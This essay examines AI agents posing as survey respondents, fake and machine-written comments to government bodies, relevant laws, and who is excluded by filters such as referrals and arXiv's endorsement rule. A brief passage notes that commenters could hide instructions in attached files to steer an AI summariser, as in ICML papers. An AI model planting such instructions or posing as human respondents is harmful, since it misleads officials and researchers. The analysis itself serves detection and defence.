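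Better panels charge more per person but can still be cheaper overall. *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter by Prolific's chief executive (Bradley, 2026), puts the cost of each good-quality respondent at $8.26 on panels that recruit and manage their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' respondents. At those rates, 1,600 good respondents would cost about $13,000 on the panels and $119,000 on the marketplaces. The figures depend on how Prolific's researchers defined quality.

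### Choosing the respondents

The strongest protection is for the pollster to choose the respondents. A probability panel is made up of people the pollster drew at random from a population list, such as home addresses. An attacker can't volunteer for it, and Westwood considers samples drawn from addresses or random phone numbers probably immune. A member could still hand the questionnaire to an AI agent, but that would corrupt only one person's answers. To corrupt fifty people's answers, an attacker would have to bribe or hack fifty members without knowing who they were.

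Telephone interviews offer similar protection if the pollster picks the numbers. An agent with a synthetic voice could answer a call, but its owner would need to control many of the phones the pollster happened to dial. Face-to-face interviews rule out agents almost entirely, since the interviewer can see who is answering.

Interviews are labour-intensive. If an interviewer earning $20 an hour needs two hours of calls to complete one interview, 1,600 interviews cost $64,000 in wages, whereas paying 1,600 online respondents $1.50 each costs $2,400. The higher cost may be reasonable for a national election poll but not for a doctoral student's experiment. Gordon adds that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones. A pollster could interview a smaller sample and use it to check whether a larger online sample has drifted.

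### Counting the agents

To estimate how many respondents are agents, researchers need to know how often their tests flag agents and how often they flag people:

share of agents = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Zhang and colleagues flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, and their tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took them in person. At that false positive rate, about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents if the tests catch every agent, and 5.6% were if the tests catch only two-thirds, as they did when a person helped one of the commercial agents. If the tests wrongly flag 6% of real people answering at home, the estimate falls to zero. The accuracy of the tests is the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

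An outside body could measure both rates inside live panels, with the companies' permission. To measure the false positive rate, it would visit a random sample of consenting members, confirm who they were, and have them answer on their own devices without an assistant watching over them. A camera in the room could confirm that they answered unaided. To measure the detection rate, it would pay several teams to open accounts and run agents on them for months, with a bonus for each survey that got through. The companies' staff wouldn't know which accounts these were, and the researchers would delete the agents' answers before anyone used the data.

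The body would then apply the same tests to ordinary respondents on every major panel and report agents separately from people who pasted in answers. It would need large samples, because nine coordinated respondents are enough to flip a poll of 1,600 with a half-point lead. Even with perfect tests, it would have to test about 600 respondents and find no agents to show with 95% confidence that agents make up fewer than 0.5% of respondents. It would also have to repeat the count several times a year. Gordon told Retraction Watch in 2026 that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

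## Whether machine-written comments to government can count as public opinion

A government agency that invites comments on a draft rule hears only from people who choose to write, so it can't estimate how closely their views match everyone else's the way a pollster can with a random sample. Language models let more people write, but they also let one sender pose as thousands of people. How much harm this impersonation does depends on whether officials read the comments for information or as a measure of public opinion.

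### What officials learn from comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to let interested people respond to a proposed regulation with "written data, views, or arguments". Weiss writes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that the agency must consider every relevant comment and justify its final decision in light of them, but doesn't have to do what any commenter asks. Because the agency isn't counting votes, one engineer who shows that a required filter fails in cold weather should have more influence than 10,000 people who write only that they dislike the rule.

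Researchers who study comments as a source of information often ignore the short ones. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on American AI policy, left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them written by individuals, because earlier work had found that such comments rarely contain anything substantive. Longer comments can change a rule. *DOCKET* (2026), which links 42.3 million comments to the provisions they discuss, found that commenters bring specialised knowledge in roughly a third of cases. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time.

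A machine-written comment can be as useful as any other to an agency that wants information. If the comment shows that the agency has misread a study, the agency should want to know, whoever sent it. The harm comes from the time staff spend reading and from false evidence, such as a made-up account of a patient's illness.

Elected officials often want to know how many of their constituents care about an issue and how strongly. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort" to show what people think. If one sender writes 10,000 letters under different names, an agency has one set of arguments to answer, but a mayor who counts the letters is badly misled about how many people care, even if every argument is correct.

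Honest letters are also a poor count of public opinion. If 20,000 people write to a regulator that serves 17 million residents, about one in 850 has written. Their letters show that some people feel strongly, which a poll can miss, but not what most residents want.

### The net neutrality comments

False comments were a problem well before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). About 8.5 million used real people's names and details without their knowledge, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

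A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8 million fake comments for the repeal of net neutrality rules, and one college student who opposed repeal used a program to produce 7 million. The New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three firms the companies had employed to collect comments agreed to pay $4.4 million.

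Many of the fake comments came from simple programs that swapped synonyms. Weiss shows how one campaign built a sentence from eight parts, each with at least three alternatives, which allowed at least 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Analysts could recognise the pattern afterwards, and one analysis classed only about 800,000 of the comments as likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those opposed repeal, although the raw count had favoured it by about 17 million to 5 million.

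The false comments therefore reversed the apparent majority. But the commissioners voted three to two for repeal, along party lines, and might have done the same if they had read only the authentic comments.

### Weiss's test on a Medicaid proposal

In October 2019, Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid the repetition that had exposed the FCC comments. He trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past public comments. Over four days, a program used the model to submit 1,001 comments to the federal website about Idaho's request to change its Medicaid scheme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss stopped the program when its comments made up more than half of the total (55.3% of 1,810), and then withdrew them.

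Weiss also asked 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell the machine's comments from the others, after training them on easier examples. They classified 49.63% of the machine's comments correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Agency staff who know the subject might have done better. But the test used a now-primitive model, and some of its comments described relevant personal experience, which the program could not have had.

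The government must reject a proposal of this kind if it doesn't further Medicaid's objectives. Courts had already blocked similar schemes in three states after officials failed to consider comments saying the schemes didn't meet that test. Invented testimony about lost coverage could therefore mislead an agency that treated comments only as evidence, even if it didn't count them.

Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The image versions worked because computers were bad at understanding pictures. Current models understand them well, so CAPTCHAs are a much weaker remedy than they were in 2019.

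### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether elected officials would treat machine-written letters like ones written by people. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and the model's.

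Legislators replied to machine-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were nearly the same. On education, machine-written letters got slightly more replies, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rates were up to about 4 points lower.

With roughly 16,000 emails of each kind, an overall gap of 2 points is unlikely to be chance, so something about the machine-written emails made some offices less likely to reply. In one email, a writer named Rebecca Johnson claimed to be a single father. Some legislators said they looked for details about their district, which the model tended to leave out. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, and a sender could easily give it the name of a local school.

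A reply is also weak evidence that staff believed a letter was genuine. An office that answers every polite email will answer the fakes too, even if its staff recognise them, which narrows the gap in reply rates. The experiment shows that machine-written letters could get through to legislators' offices in 2020, but not that they could change a legislator's vote or a law.

Replying can expose a false letter. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura reports that two North Carolina county commissioners in 2025 answered emails that seemed to come from constituents and supported a gas pipeline. The constituents said they hadn't sent them. Kreps and Kriner's constituents were invented, so nobody could have told the legislators that the letters were false.

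### Southern California's gas heaters

The pipeline emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells software for political campaigns and calls itself "AI-powered". CiviClick was also involved in the best-known recent case, at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In 2025 the district's board considered two rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Under the rules, the target was for heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

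The board received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, while a typical agenda item gets fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid, according to its story, which GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

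Staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied: two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Staff also found that several messages, supposedly from different people, had come from a single CiviClick address. Another message thanked the district's chief executive for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

Three denials out of five replies are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the messages being false, even if the people who replied were typical. They may not have been, since someone surprised by the question might be more likely to answer it, or more likely to delete it as spam. The shared address doesn't prove the messages were false either, because a campaign company can send messages for people who have agreed to it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more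 than half a million people. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. The company offers AI tools for personalising letters, but Takemura reports that Clevinger denies using them in this campaign. Planning Magazine found that the district didn't reach a firm conclusion. If Clevinger is right, the most famous example of AI-written public comment was not written by AI, although at least three people would still have been misrepresented.

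On 6 June 2025, the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious reason to say so. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. About 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules. The emails could have decided such a close vote, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

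### Eighty-five letters in the Bay Area

When the Bay Area Air District in northern California planned to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, dozens of letters warned about the expense. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of them, and that the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid for it. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the campaign's emails used people's names without their consent, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports the rules.

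In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Council claimed victory. Green also found that the oil company Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of the year. The Council did not say what the money was for, so the donation doesn't show that Chevron paid for the letters.

Small councils and boards may be easier to mislead than federal agencies. Their officials usually hear from almost nobody, so 85 letters can look like widespread local anger, yet that is too few to arouse much suspicion. Some local politicians, however, know their constituents well enough to notice a strange name. In August 2026, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* reported that officials in several American communities were receiving seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

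### Objections and complaints in Britain

British public bodies have a different problem, because much of the machine-written text they receive comes from people with real grievances. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. An association of local government lawyers says most complaints have grown to as much as ten times their former length, and the longest known one runs to about 200 pages. Some complaints cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to check whether the complaint itself is valid. These details come from 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

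One British service lets a resident object to housing projects once and then uses AI to send the objection to every project under review. The resident is real and opposes the housing, so nobody has lied. But if 40 projects are under review, the planners for each one receive an objection from someone who may never have looked at it. Councils are supposed to decide on planning grounds, not by the number of objectors, so these objections mainly waste planners' time. But a councillor who does count objections will overestimate how many people studied the plans.

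The researcher Chris Schmitz has collected 84 possible cases of what he calls "agentic flooding" from 11 jurisdictions, including petitions to the German parliament. Most of the 84 services had steady numbers until 2022 and rapid growth afterwards. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article, reports that complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year. Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the growth, and because the services were picked as possible cases of flooding, they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

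A complaint is also easier to interpret than an opinion. If 7,000 tenants complain of damp and their flats are damp, the ombudsman has learned something true about housing, whoever wrote the complaints. The ombudsman can check by inspecting the flats, but an official who wants to check an opinion has to ask the person who is supposed to hold it.

### Borrowed names, helped writers and invented people

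Arguments about AI comments often run together three acts that do very different damage.

| Act | Value as information | Value as a sign of public feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Using a real person's name without consent | The arguments may be sound, but any personal story is false | None, and the person may hold the opposite view |
| Helping a real person write | The same as any other comment, if the person checks the facts | Genuine, but it reveals less about how strongly the person feels |
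| Inventing a person | The arguments may be sound, but any personal story is false | None |

Using a real person's name also harms that person, who may find a stranger's political views attached to their name in a public record. But officials can ask that person whether they sent the comment. Fraud under an invented name is harder to discover because there is no one to ask or to complain.

California already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who hadn't consented. It did not explicitly prohibit the companies that employ lobbyists from doing so. AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026, extends the prohibition to those companies, as Ho explains in *AB 1736*, an analysis for the state legislature. Ho describes the law as covering messages to state officials, so it may not protect a regional board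 like South Coast's.

A second Californian law, SB 1159, covers more senders. Cabaldon wrote it, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to give the false impression that a human being, whether real or invented, has written to, appeared before or otherwise dealt with a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "members of the public" covered by the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), protects people who use AI to help them participate, provided that the amount they send is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That would allow the letter about a cancelled bus route that Schneier and Sanders defend, but perhaps not a service that objects to every housing project at once.

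SB 1159 has two weaknesses. First, it bans only false messages that involve AI, so it would not cover the South Coast emails if CiviClick's denial is true. It also would not cover a clerk who copied 1,000 names from a phone book by hand. Second, the ban is hard to enforce. It carries no penalty of its own, and when senators asked how local governments would tell bots from people, Cabaldon replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties, according to Citizen Portal. The law allows agencies to use certain AI detection tools, but California wrote its standard for those tools with images, video and audio in mind, so it is little help with email.

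California's older law on bots has a different gap. It prohibits using a bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, as a California Assembly analysis explains. The election provision does not cover a vote by an air quality board.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, commissioned a report on mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments, which Balla and colleagues completed in 2021. The Conference then recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, flag those they identify as computer-generated, and let people whose names have been misused ask to have the comment removed or made anonymous. This advice suits an agency that wants information, since it can still consider a good argument after removing the false name. But grouping works best on repeated text, and language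 models can word every comment differently.

Agencies can also disregard comments that are clearly fake, such as the at least ten comments on net neutrality that someone calling himself Elvis Presley sent the FCC in 2017. They can't disregard a comment on those grounds if it makes a relevant argument under a plausible name.

### Software that reads the comments

Agencies that receive thousands of comments also use AI to group and summarise them. Planning Magazine mentions that California is using it on feedback about how AI affects jobs, and Wiltshire Council in England is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. Former US officials warn that courts may overturn federal decisions if agencies use AI in making them, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

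Agencies have a duty to consider every relevant comment, so missing one is a legal risk. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and 40 of them contain important new evidence. A program that finds 95% of those 40 will still miss two, and either could lead to a lawsuit. This can easily happen when a doctor adds one sentence about a drug interaction to a campaign's standard letter. The program groups the letter with 5,000 similar ones, and staff read a typical example that doesn't include the sentence.

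Summaries can also shift the balance of opinion. *DOCKET* tested language models as commenters and found that the models mostly made the points that government bodies and companies make, and rarely those of unions, campaigners or individuals. Asking the models to adopt a persona didn't change this. The test covered only writing comments, so it doesn't prove that models neglect the same groups when they summarise. But an agency should check for this before relying on a model's summary, because a summary that leaves out the unions' arguments will look complete to somebody who hasn't read the original comments.

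Agencies don't appear to have published error rates for these systems, but AAAI's AI reviewer gives some idea of what to expect. It was weakest at judging which flaws were significant, and an agency needs the same judgement to sort comments. Commenters could also tell the model to put their point first by hiding instructions in an attached file, as ICML did in its papers.

Counting how many comments support each side is easier, and a few errors among 20,000 hardly matter. But even accurate software will include comments filed under false names in the count.

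### Whether the comments change decisions

The district would need many more than five answers to learn whether the South Coast emails were genuine. With about 385 replies from a random sample, it could estimate the share of false emails to within 5 percentage points. At the response rate it got, that would mean contacting more than 13,000 people, and those who answered might still differ from those who didn't. It would do better to ask CiviClick for a record of when and how each person consented, then check those records by telephoning or visiting a small random sample of those people.

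That would show whether the emails were false but not whether they influenced officials. An experiment could test this without deceiving a real agency. Researchers would give officials the same draft rule and the same summary of arguments, but tell some that 200 people had written in opposition and others that 20,000 had. They would then ask all of them whether to delay the rule. If 40% would normally recommend a delay, about 390 officials in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 50% four times out of five. A third group could be told that an organised campaign had sent the 20,000 comments and that nobody had verified the names. If that warning removed the effect, labelling unverified comments would be a simple remedy.

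Officials may behave differently when real jobs and lawsuits are at stake, so researchers would also need evidence from actual decisions. Public records could show what the Bay Area district's staff planned to recommend before the 85 letters arrived. If earlier drafts already proposed a one-year delay, the letters had little effect on that proposal. *DOCKET* offers a way to trace wording from comments into final federal regulations. Researchers could compare how often agencies adopt points from long machine-written comments and from human ones that make similar arguments. That would measure the influence of the comments' arguments but not of their number, which could affect a board member who heard there were 20,000 emails but never read them.

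Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on local polls and public meetings. Polls could also help measure the influence of the emails. Before its next vote on gas heaters, the South Coast district could survey a random sample of residents and publish the result. Over many such decisions, researchers could see whether the board followed the poll or the emails when the two disagreed.

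## Who is kept out by each filter

An air quality board that checked every commenter's identity would keep out invented residents, but it would also lose some real ones who couldn't or wouldn't prove who they were. Every filter turns away some honest people, and they are rarely a random selection. How many an institution should be willing to lose depends partly on facts and partly on what it thinks it owes outsiders.

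### People nobody refers

Americans find up to half of all jobs through social contacts, according to Walsh (2017). BenefitsPRO (2024) reports a study in which referred candidates were 4.5 times as likely as others to get the job. People of color made up less than half of the referred candidates but more than 60% of the rest.

Referrals reduce the share of people of color among hires only modestly while employers still consider everyone. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 have referrals. The employer hires 9% of those with a referral and 2% of those without. If half of the referred applicants and 60% of the others are people of color, then people of color make up 59% of applicants and 57% of hires. If the employer stops reading applications without referrals, people of color make up only 50% of hires. A surge of machine-written letters encourages employers to give up on open applications,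 and so increases the harm from referrals.

The pay-data company PayScale, writing in TLNT, found that white women were 12% less likely to receive a referral than otherwise similar white men, men of color 26% less likely and women of color 35% less likely.

One reason is homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) describes a 1977 study of 240 categories of people, defined by traits such as age, religion and occupation. In every category, members were more likely than non-members to name someone in that category as their closest friend. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2020) shows in a model that homophily can give the majority a growing advantage in referrals even if both groups start out equal and invest equally in their skills.

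A recruitment drive in Malawi suggests that who people know is only part of the explanation. J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi* describes a 2011 experiment with 767 applicants for survey interviewer jobs. Researchers asked each applicant to refer a friend or relative, and randomly told them to name a man, name a woman, or choose freely. Women were 38% of the original applicants but only 30% of those referred when applicants could choose. Men with a free choice named another man 77% of the time, although they were just as likely to know qualified women. The figures imply that about 18% of women and 11% of men named a qualified woman.

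In the experiment, men didn't refer more women when they were paid more for better candidates, but they did refer qualified women when told to name a woman. An employer could therefore widen its referrals by changing how it asks for them. It may not want to, because the best candidates came from men who were told to name men and paid more for better candidates. The people making referrals were also competing for the same jobs, so they may have avoided naming strong rivals. Existing employees might choose differently.

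Even people who get a referral don't benefit equally. The Root's *You’re More Likely to Be Hired if You’re Referred by Someone White* reports research by Fabiana Silva on pairs of applicants of the same race with identical skills and experience. The applicant referred by a white person was more likely to get the job.

Some evidence favors referrals. Walsh describes a study by Adina Sterling and Jennifer Merluzzi of nearly 16,000 people hired by an American sales organization. Black employees who had been referred were 1.2 times as likely to be promoted as Black employees who hadn't, though this didn't close the gap with white colleagues. Referrals made little difference to women's promotions. In a follow-up exercise, business students playing managers relied more on hard data when they judged Black employees, but less so if somebody had vouched for the person. A referral may therefore protect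 people from biased screening. But the study covers only people the company hired, and a referral can't help those who never found anyone to refer them.

### Newcomers looking for an endorser

arXiv's endorsement rule puts a similar burden on authors. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as saying that the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish. The difficulty is that a skilled beginner with no contacts has to get past the same rule. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. Someone working alone, or at a university where few colleagues post on arXiv, has to write to strangers.

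If each stranger has a 5% chance of agreeing to endorse a newcomer, an honest newcomer who asks ten of them still has a 60% chance of having no endorser. arXiv also tells people not to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once. Some established authors refuse every request because they have no time to sort through them. Others set their own conditions, such as the LinkedIn identity badge that Monperrus requires.

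arXiv's help for newcomers consists mostly of instructions for finding an endorser. *Math Endorsement* suggests sending that person a draft or a link to a scholarly profile. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability and asking arXiv for an accommodation. By this account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no other list of endorsers. The exchange took place in the week before arXiv tightened the rule, when people without an institutional address already needed an endorser.

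That is one person's account of one case, so it can't show how many sound papers the rule keeps out. arXiv notes that people without an endorser can still post their work on their own websites or send it to a journal. Some post it on other archives while they ask for an endorser on public forums. People kept out of arXiv can still publish, but they lose its readers, who are the main thing it offers an unknown author with no university affiliation.

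### Fees and caps

A fee is harder to pay without a grant. Research4Life's *My research journey* (2023) describes the publication charges at many open-access journals. Funders sometimes cover these charges, but an independent researcher in a poorer country can't count on that. This is only indirect evidence about submission fees, which would probably be much smaller. But authors would lose a submission fee even if the journal rejected their work, whereas they normally pay a publication charge only after acceptance.

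Fee waivers help if the institution can identify who needs them. A waiver based on country is simple to run, but it doesn't help an unemployed researcher in London, and a paper mill can use it by naming an author in an eligible country. If the institution asks for proof of income instead, applicants have to gather documents and staff have to read them. If it waives the fee for anyone who asks, dishonest senders will ask too.

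A monthly cap does much less harm to newcomers, because it doesn't block a first submission and most people have only one. Avasthi (2026), a preprint advocate, makes the fullest case against arXiv's cap and lists the people it is likely to affect: a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone with a conference deadline. Avasthi adds that because rejected papers count towards the cap, authors have a reason to hold back unusual work.

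Large groups can avoid the limit most easily because their members can take turns submitting, and Avasthi notes that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. The student can't do this, but with five single-author chapters ready in May, could post two that month, two in June and the last in July. The two-month delay is annoying but much less serious than exclusion. Avasthi's complaint about rejections is stronger, because one moderator's mistake can use up half of an honest author's allowance for the month.

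### People who can't or won't prove who they are

Identity checks turn away people without the right document, phone or address. Someone who has just moved, or who shares a relative's phone, may fail checks like Verasight's even though they are who they say they are.

Excluding people can also make a poll's result wrong. Suppose 10% of adults can't pass the check and favor candidate A by 60% to 40%, while everyone else is evenly split. A's true support is 51%, a lead of 2 points, but the verified sample shows a tie. That error is as large as the one 33 false respondents could cause in a poll of 1,600. Pollsters can correct for it if they know which groups are missing, but not if people who fail the check differ from everyone else in ways nobody has measured.

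Other people have the documents but don't want to show them, such as an employee who wants to criticise their own industry in a public comment. A personhood credential would let them comment without giving the agency their name, but they would first have to get the credential. If the issuer requires official documents, people without any are still excluded. Other issuers could verify people through their social connections, but that would again put those with few connections at a disadvantage.

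### What a live test demands

A live test can be fairer than a referral because applicants don't need contacts to do well, but it keeps out people who can't attend. If a supervised test requires a $150 journey, ten applications cost $1,500 in travel, far more than any submission fee discussed for journals. An employer that tests only its last five candidates in person could pay for all their travel with $750.

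Remote interviews remove the need to travel, and an AI interviewer is available at midnight, which suits people who can't take time off work or find childcare. But applicants still need a working internet connection, a quiet room and some confidence on camera.

A spoken test is a poor measure of a programmer who stammers, and a deaf applicant may not be able to take it at all. Institutions can offer extra time, an interpreter or typed questions. But a model can write answers typed at home, so applicants who need to type may have the inconvenience of coming to a supervised room.

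### The harm of leaving a channel open

Honest senders also lose when an institution does nothing. Good papers on arXiv can wait days or weeks behind bad ones, and CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held for checking has risen faster than the rejection rate. *Clarkesworld* and curl both had to close for a time. Sethi also cites tldraw, a software project that stopped accepting code from outsiders, and argues that people early in their careers lose the chance to get feedback from experienced ones.

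Suppose a magazine receives 400 honest stories and 600 machine-written ones, and has time to read 500. If it picked at random, it would miss about 200 of the honest stories. A filter that removes 80% of the machine-written stories and 5% of the honest ones would leave 500, so the magazine could read everything that remained and would miss only the 20 honest stories the filter removed.

This is a strong argument for filters, even fairly inaccurate ones. The best reply is that the 20 may be the same people each time. If ten magazines each ignore half the stories they receive at random, a writer who sends a story to all ten has about a one in 1,000 chance that nobody reads it. If all ten use the same filter and it reacts to the writer's style, the writer may never be read anywhere. Weak detectors did this to second-language writers. Even with a small error rate, then, a few people can be shut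 out everywhere, and this is more likely when institutions share a detector, an ID supplier or a list of trusted names.

Avasthi also questions whether readers' time has to be the limit. arXiv's cap limits submissions to what volunteers have time to check, and Avasthi would rather have machines do more of the checking. That would leave room for more honest authors, but only if the machines' mistakes don't keep out the same people as the humans' mistakes did.

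### A fast queue and a slow one

A gentler filter lets trusted or easily checked work through quickly and reviews everything else more slowly. arXiv already does something similar by letting most established authors through with little delay. The best evidence that slower review can save honest work from wrongful rejection comes from *Clarkesworld*, which has published some of the stories its automated check held back, though this depends on Clarke being willing to read them.

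*Open Letter* proposes a version for arXiv in which people without an endorser could submit provisionally and arXiv's own reviewers would decide. These people would wait for a decision instead of searching for contacts to endorse them. Moderators would also have more to read, which the endorsement rule was supposed to prevent.

Avasthi would sort papers by evidence instead of reputation. Papers linked to raw data, code and records of how the work developed would move faster than papers that readers must take entirely on trust. This is attractive because an unknown author can qualify on a first attempt. But a philosopher or a pure mathematician may have no data to attach, and agents are getting better at producing plausible records. Good records also don't make a paper worth reading. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier to expect many papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about".

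However submissions are sorted, the slow queue needs enough readers. If 60 papers join it each week and moderators get through 50, after six months 260 are waiting and a new paper faces a delay of more than five weeks, which keeps growing. At that point, the delay amounts to rejection. An institution can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its readers' time for unknown submitters and moving them to the fast queue after a few sound papers. Similarly, an employer could reserve half its interviews for applicants without referrals.

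### Lotteries and appeals

A funder that receives more good bids than it can support can choose at random among those that pass a quality threshold. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. A lottery gives an unknown researcher with an adequate bid the same chance as a famous one, and removes the reward for improving a bid beyond the threshold.

A lottery also rewards people for entering more often. If 200 bids pass and the funder can support 50, a researcher with one bid has a 25% chance of a grant, while a researcher with four has about a 68% chance of at least one. The funder therefore needs to cap entries per person, which requires some way to tell people apart. The lottery also doesn't help anyone whom assessors wrongly put below the threshold.

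Appeals can correct such mistakes. According to Particle News, arXiv bans an author for unchecked AI output only after a moderator documents the problem and a section chair confirms it, and the author can then appeal. Checks like these make sense for a serious penalty that affects few people.

Appeals work less well for ordinary rejections. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 80 honest authors, half of them appeal and 90% of the appeals succeed. Then 36 rejections are reversed and 44 stand, and those 44 people may be the ones with the least time, confidence or English. People can also appeal only against decisions they know about, so someone whom no employee thought of referring has nothing to appeal against.

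An institution could find some of these errors itself by rereading a random sample of its rejections. If the detector also correctly flagged 1,800 machine-written papers, a 5% sample of all 1,880 rejections would be 94 papers, about four of them by honest authors. Rereading the sample would help few of the wrongly rejected authors, but the institution could use it to estimate how often it was wrong about those who don't object.

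### What data could settle

Most institutions don't know whom their filters turn away, and many could find out. Sterling advises employers to record how each hire arrived and compare the groups. arXiv could let 300 randomly chosen newcomers without an endorser submit anyway, mix their papers with those of endorsed newcomers, and have moderators judge them all without knowing who had been endorsed. If moderators found 20% of the unendorsed papers acceptable, arXiv would know the true share to within about 5 percentage points. It could also see whether the acceptable papers came mostly from particular countries or from people outside universities.

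The result wouldn't settle what arXiv should do. If checking each paper took an hour, moderators would spend five hours for every acceptable paper by an unendorsed author. People who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether that was a fair use of volunteers' time. Some would rather spend it on the authors already waiting, because they put less value on a stranger's chance to take part.

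arXiv and Avasthi may also disagree about what a preprint server is for. According to Gault (2026), arXiv's problems include thin papers and "salami papers", which spread one study over several articles. Avasthi thinks a preprint server should welcome small, unfinished results. A trial could measure how many such papers the cap prevents, but arXiv would consider the reduction a success and Avasthi would consider it a failure.

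How strict a filter should be can reasonably differ between institutions, partly because some of the people kept out can go elsewhere and others can't. How much weight to give that difference is a matter of judgment. A magazine may choose to read only writers it already knows, and a rejected author can try another magazine. A resident who wants to comment on a rule about their own heating has only one regulator to write to, so a filter acceptable for short stories may be too strict there.
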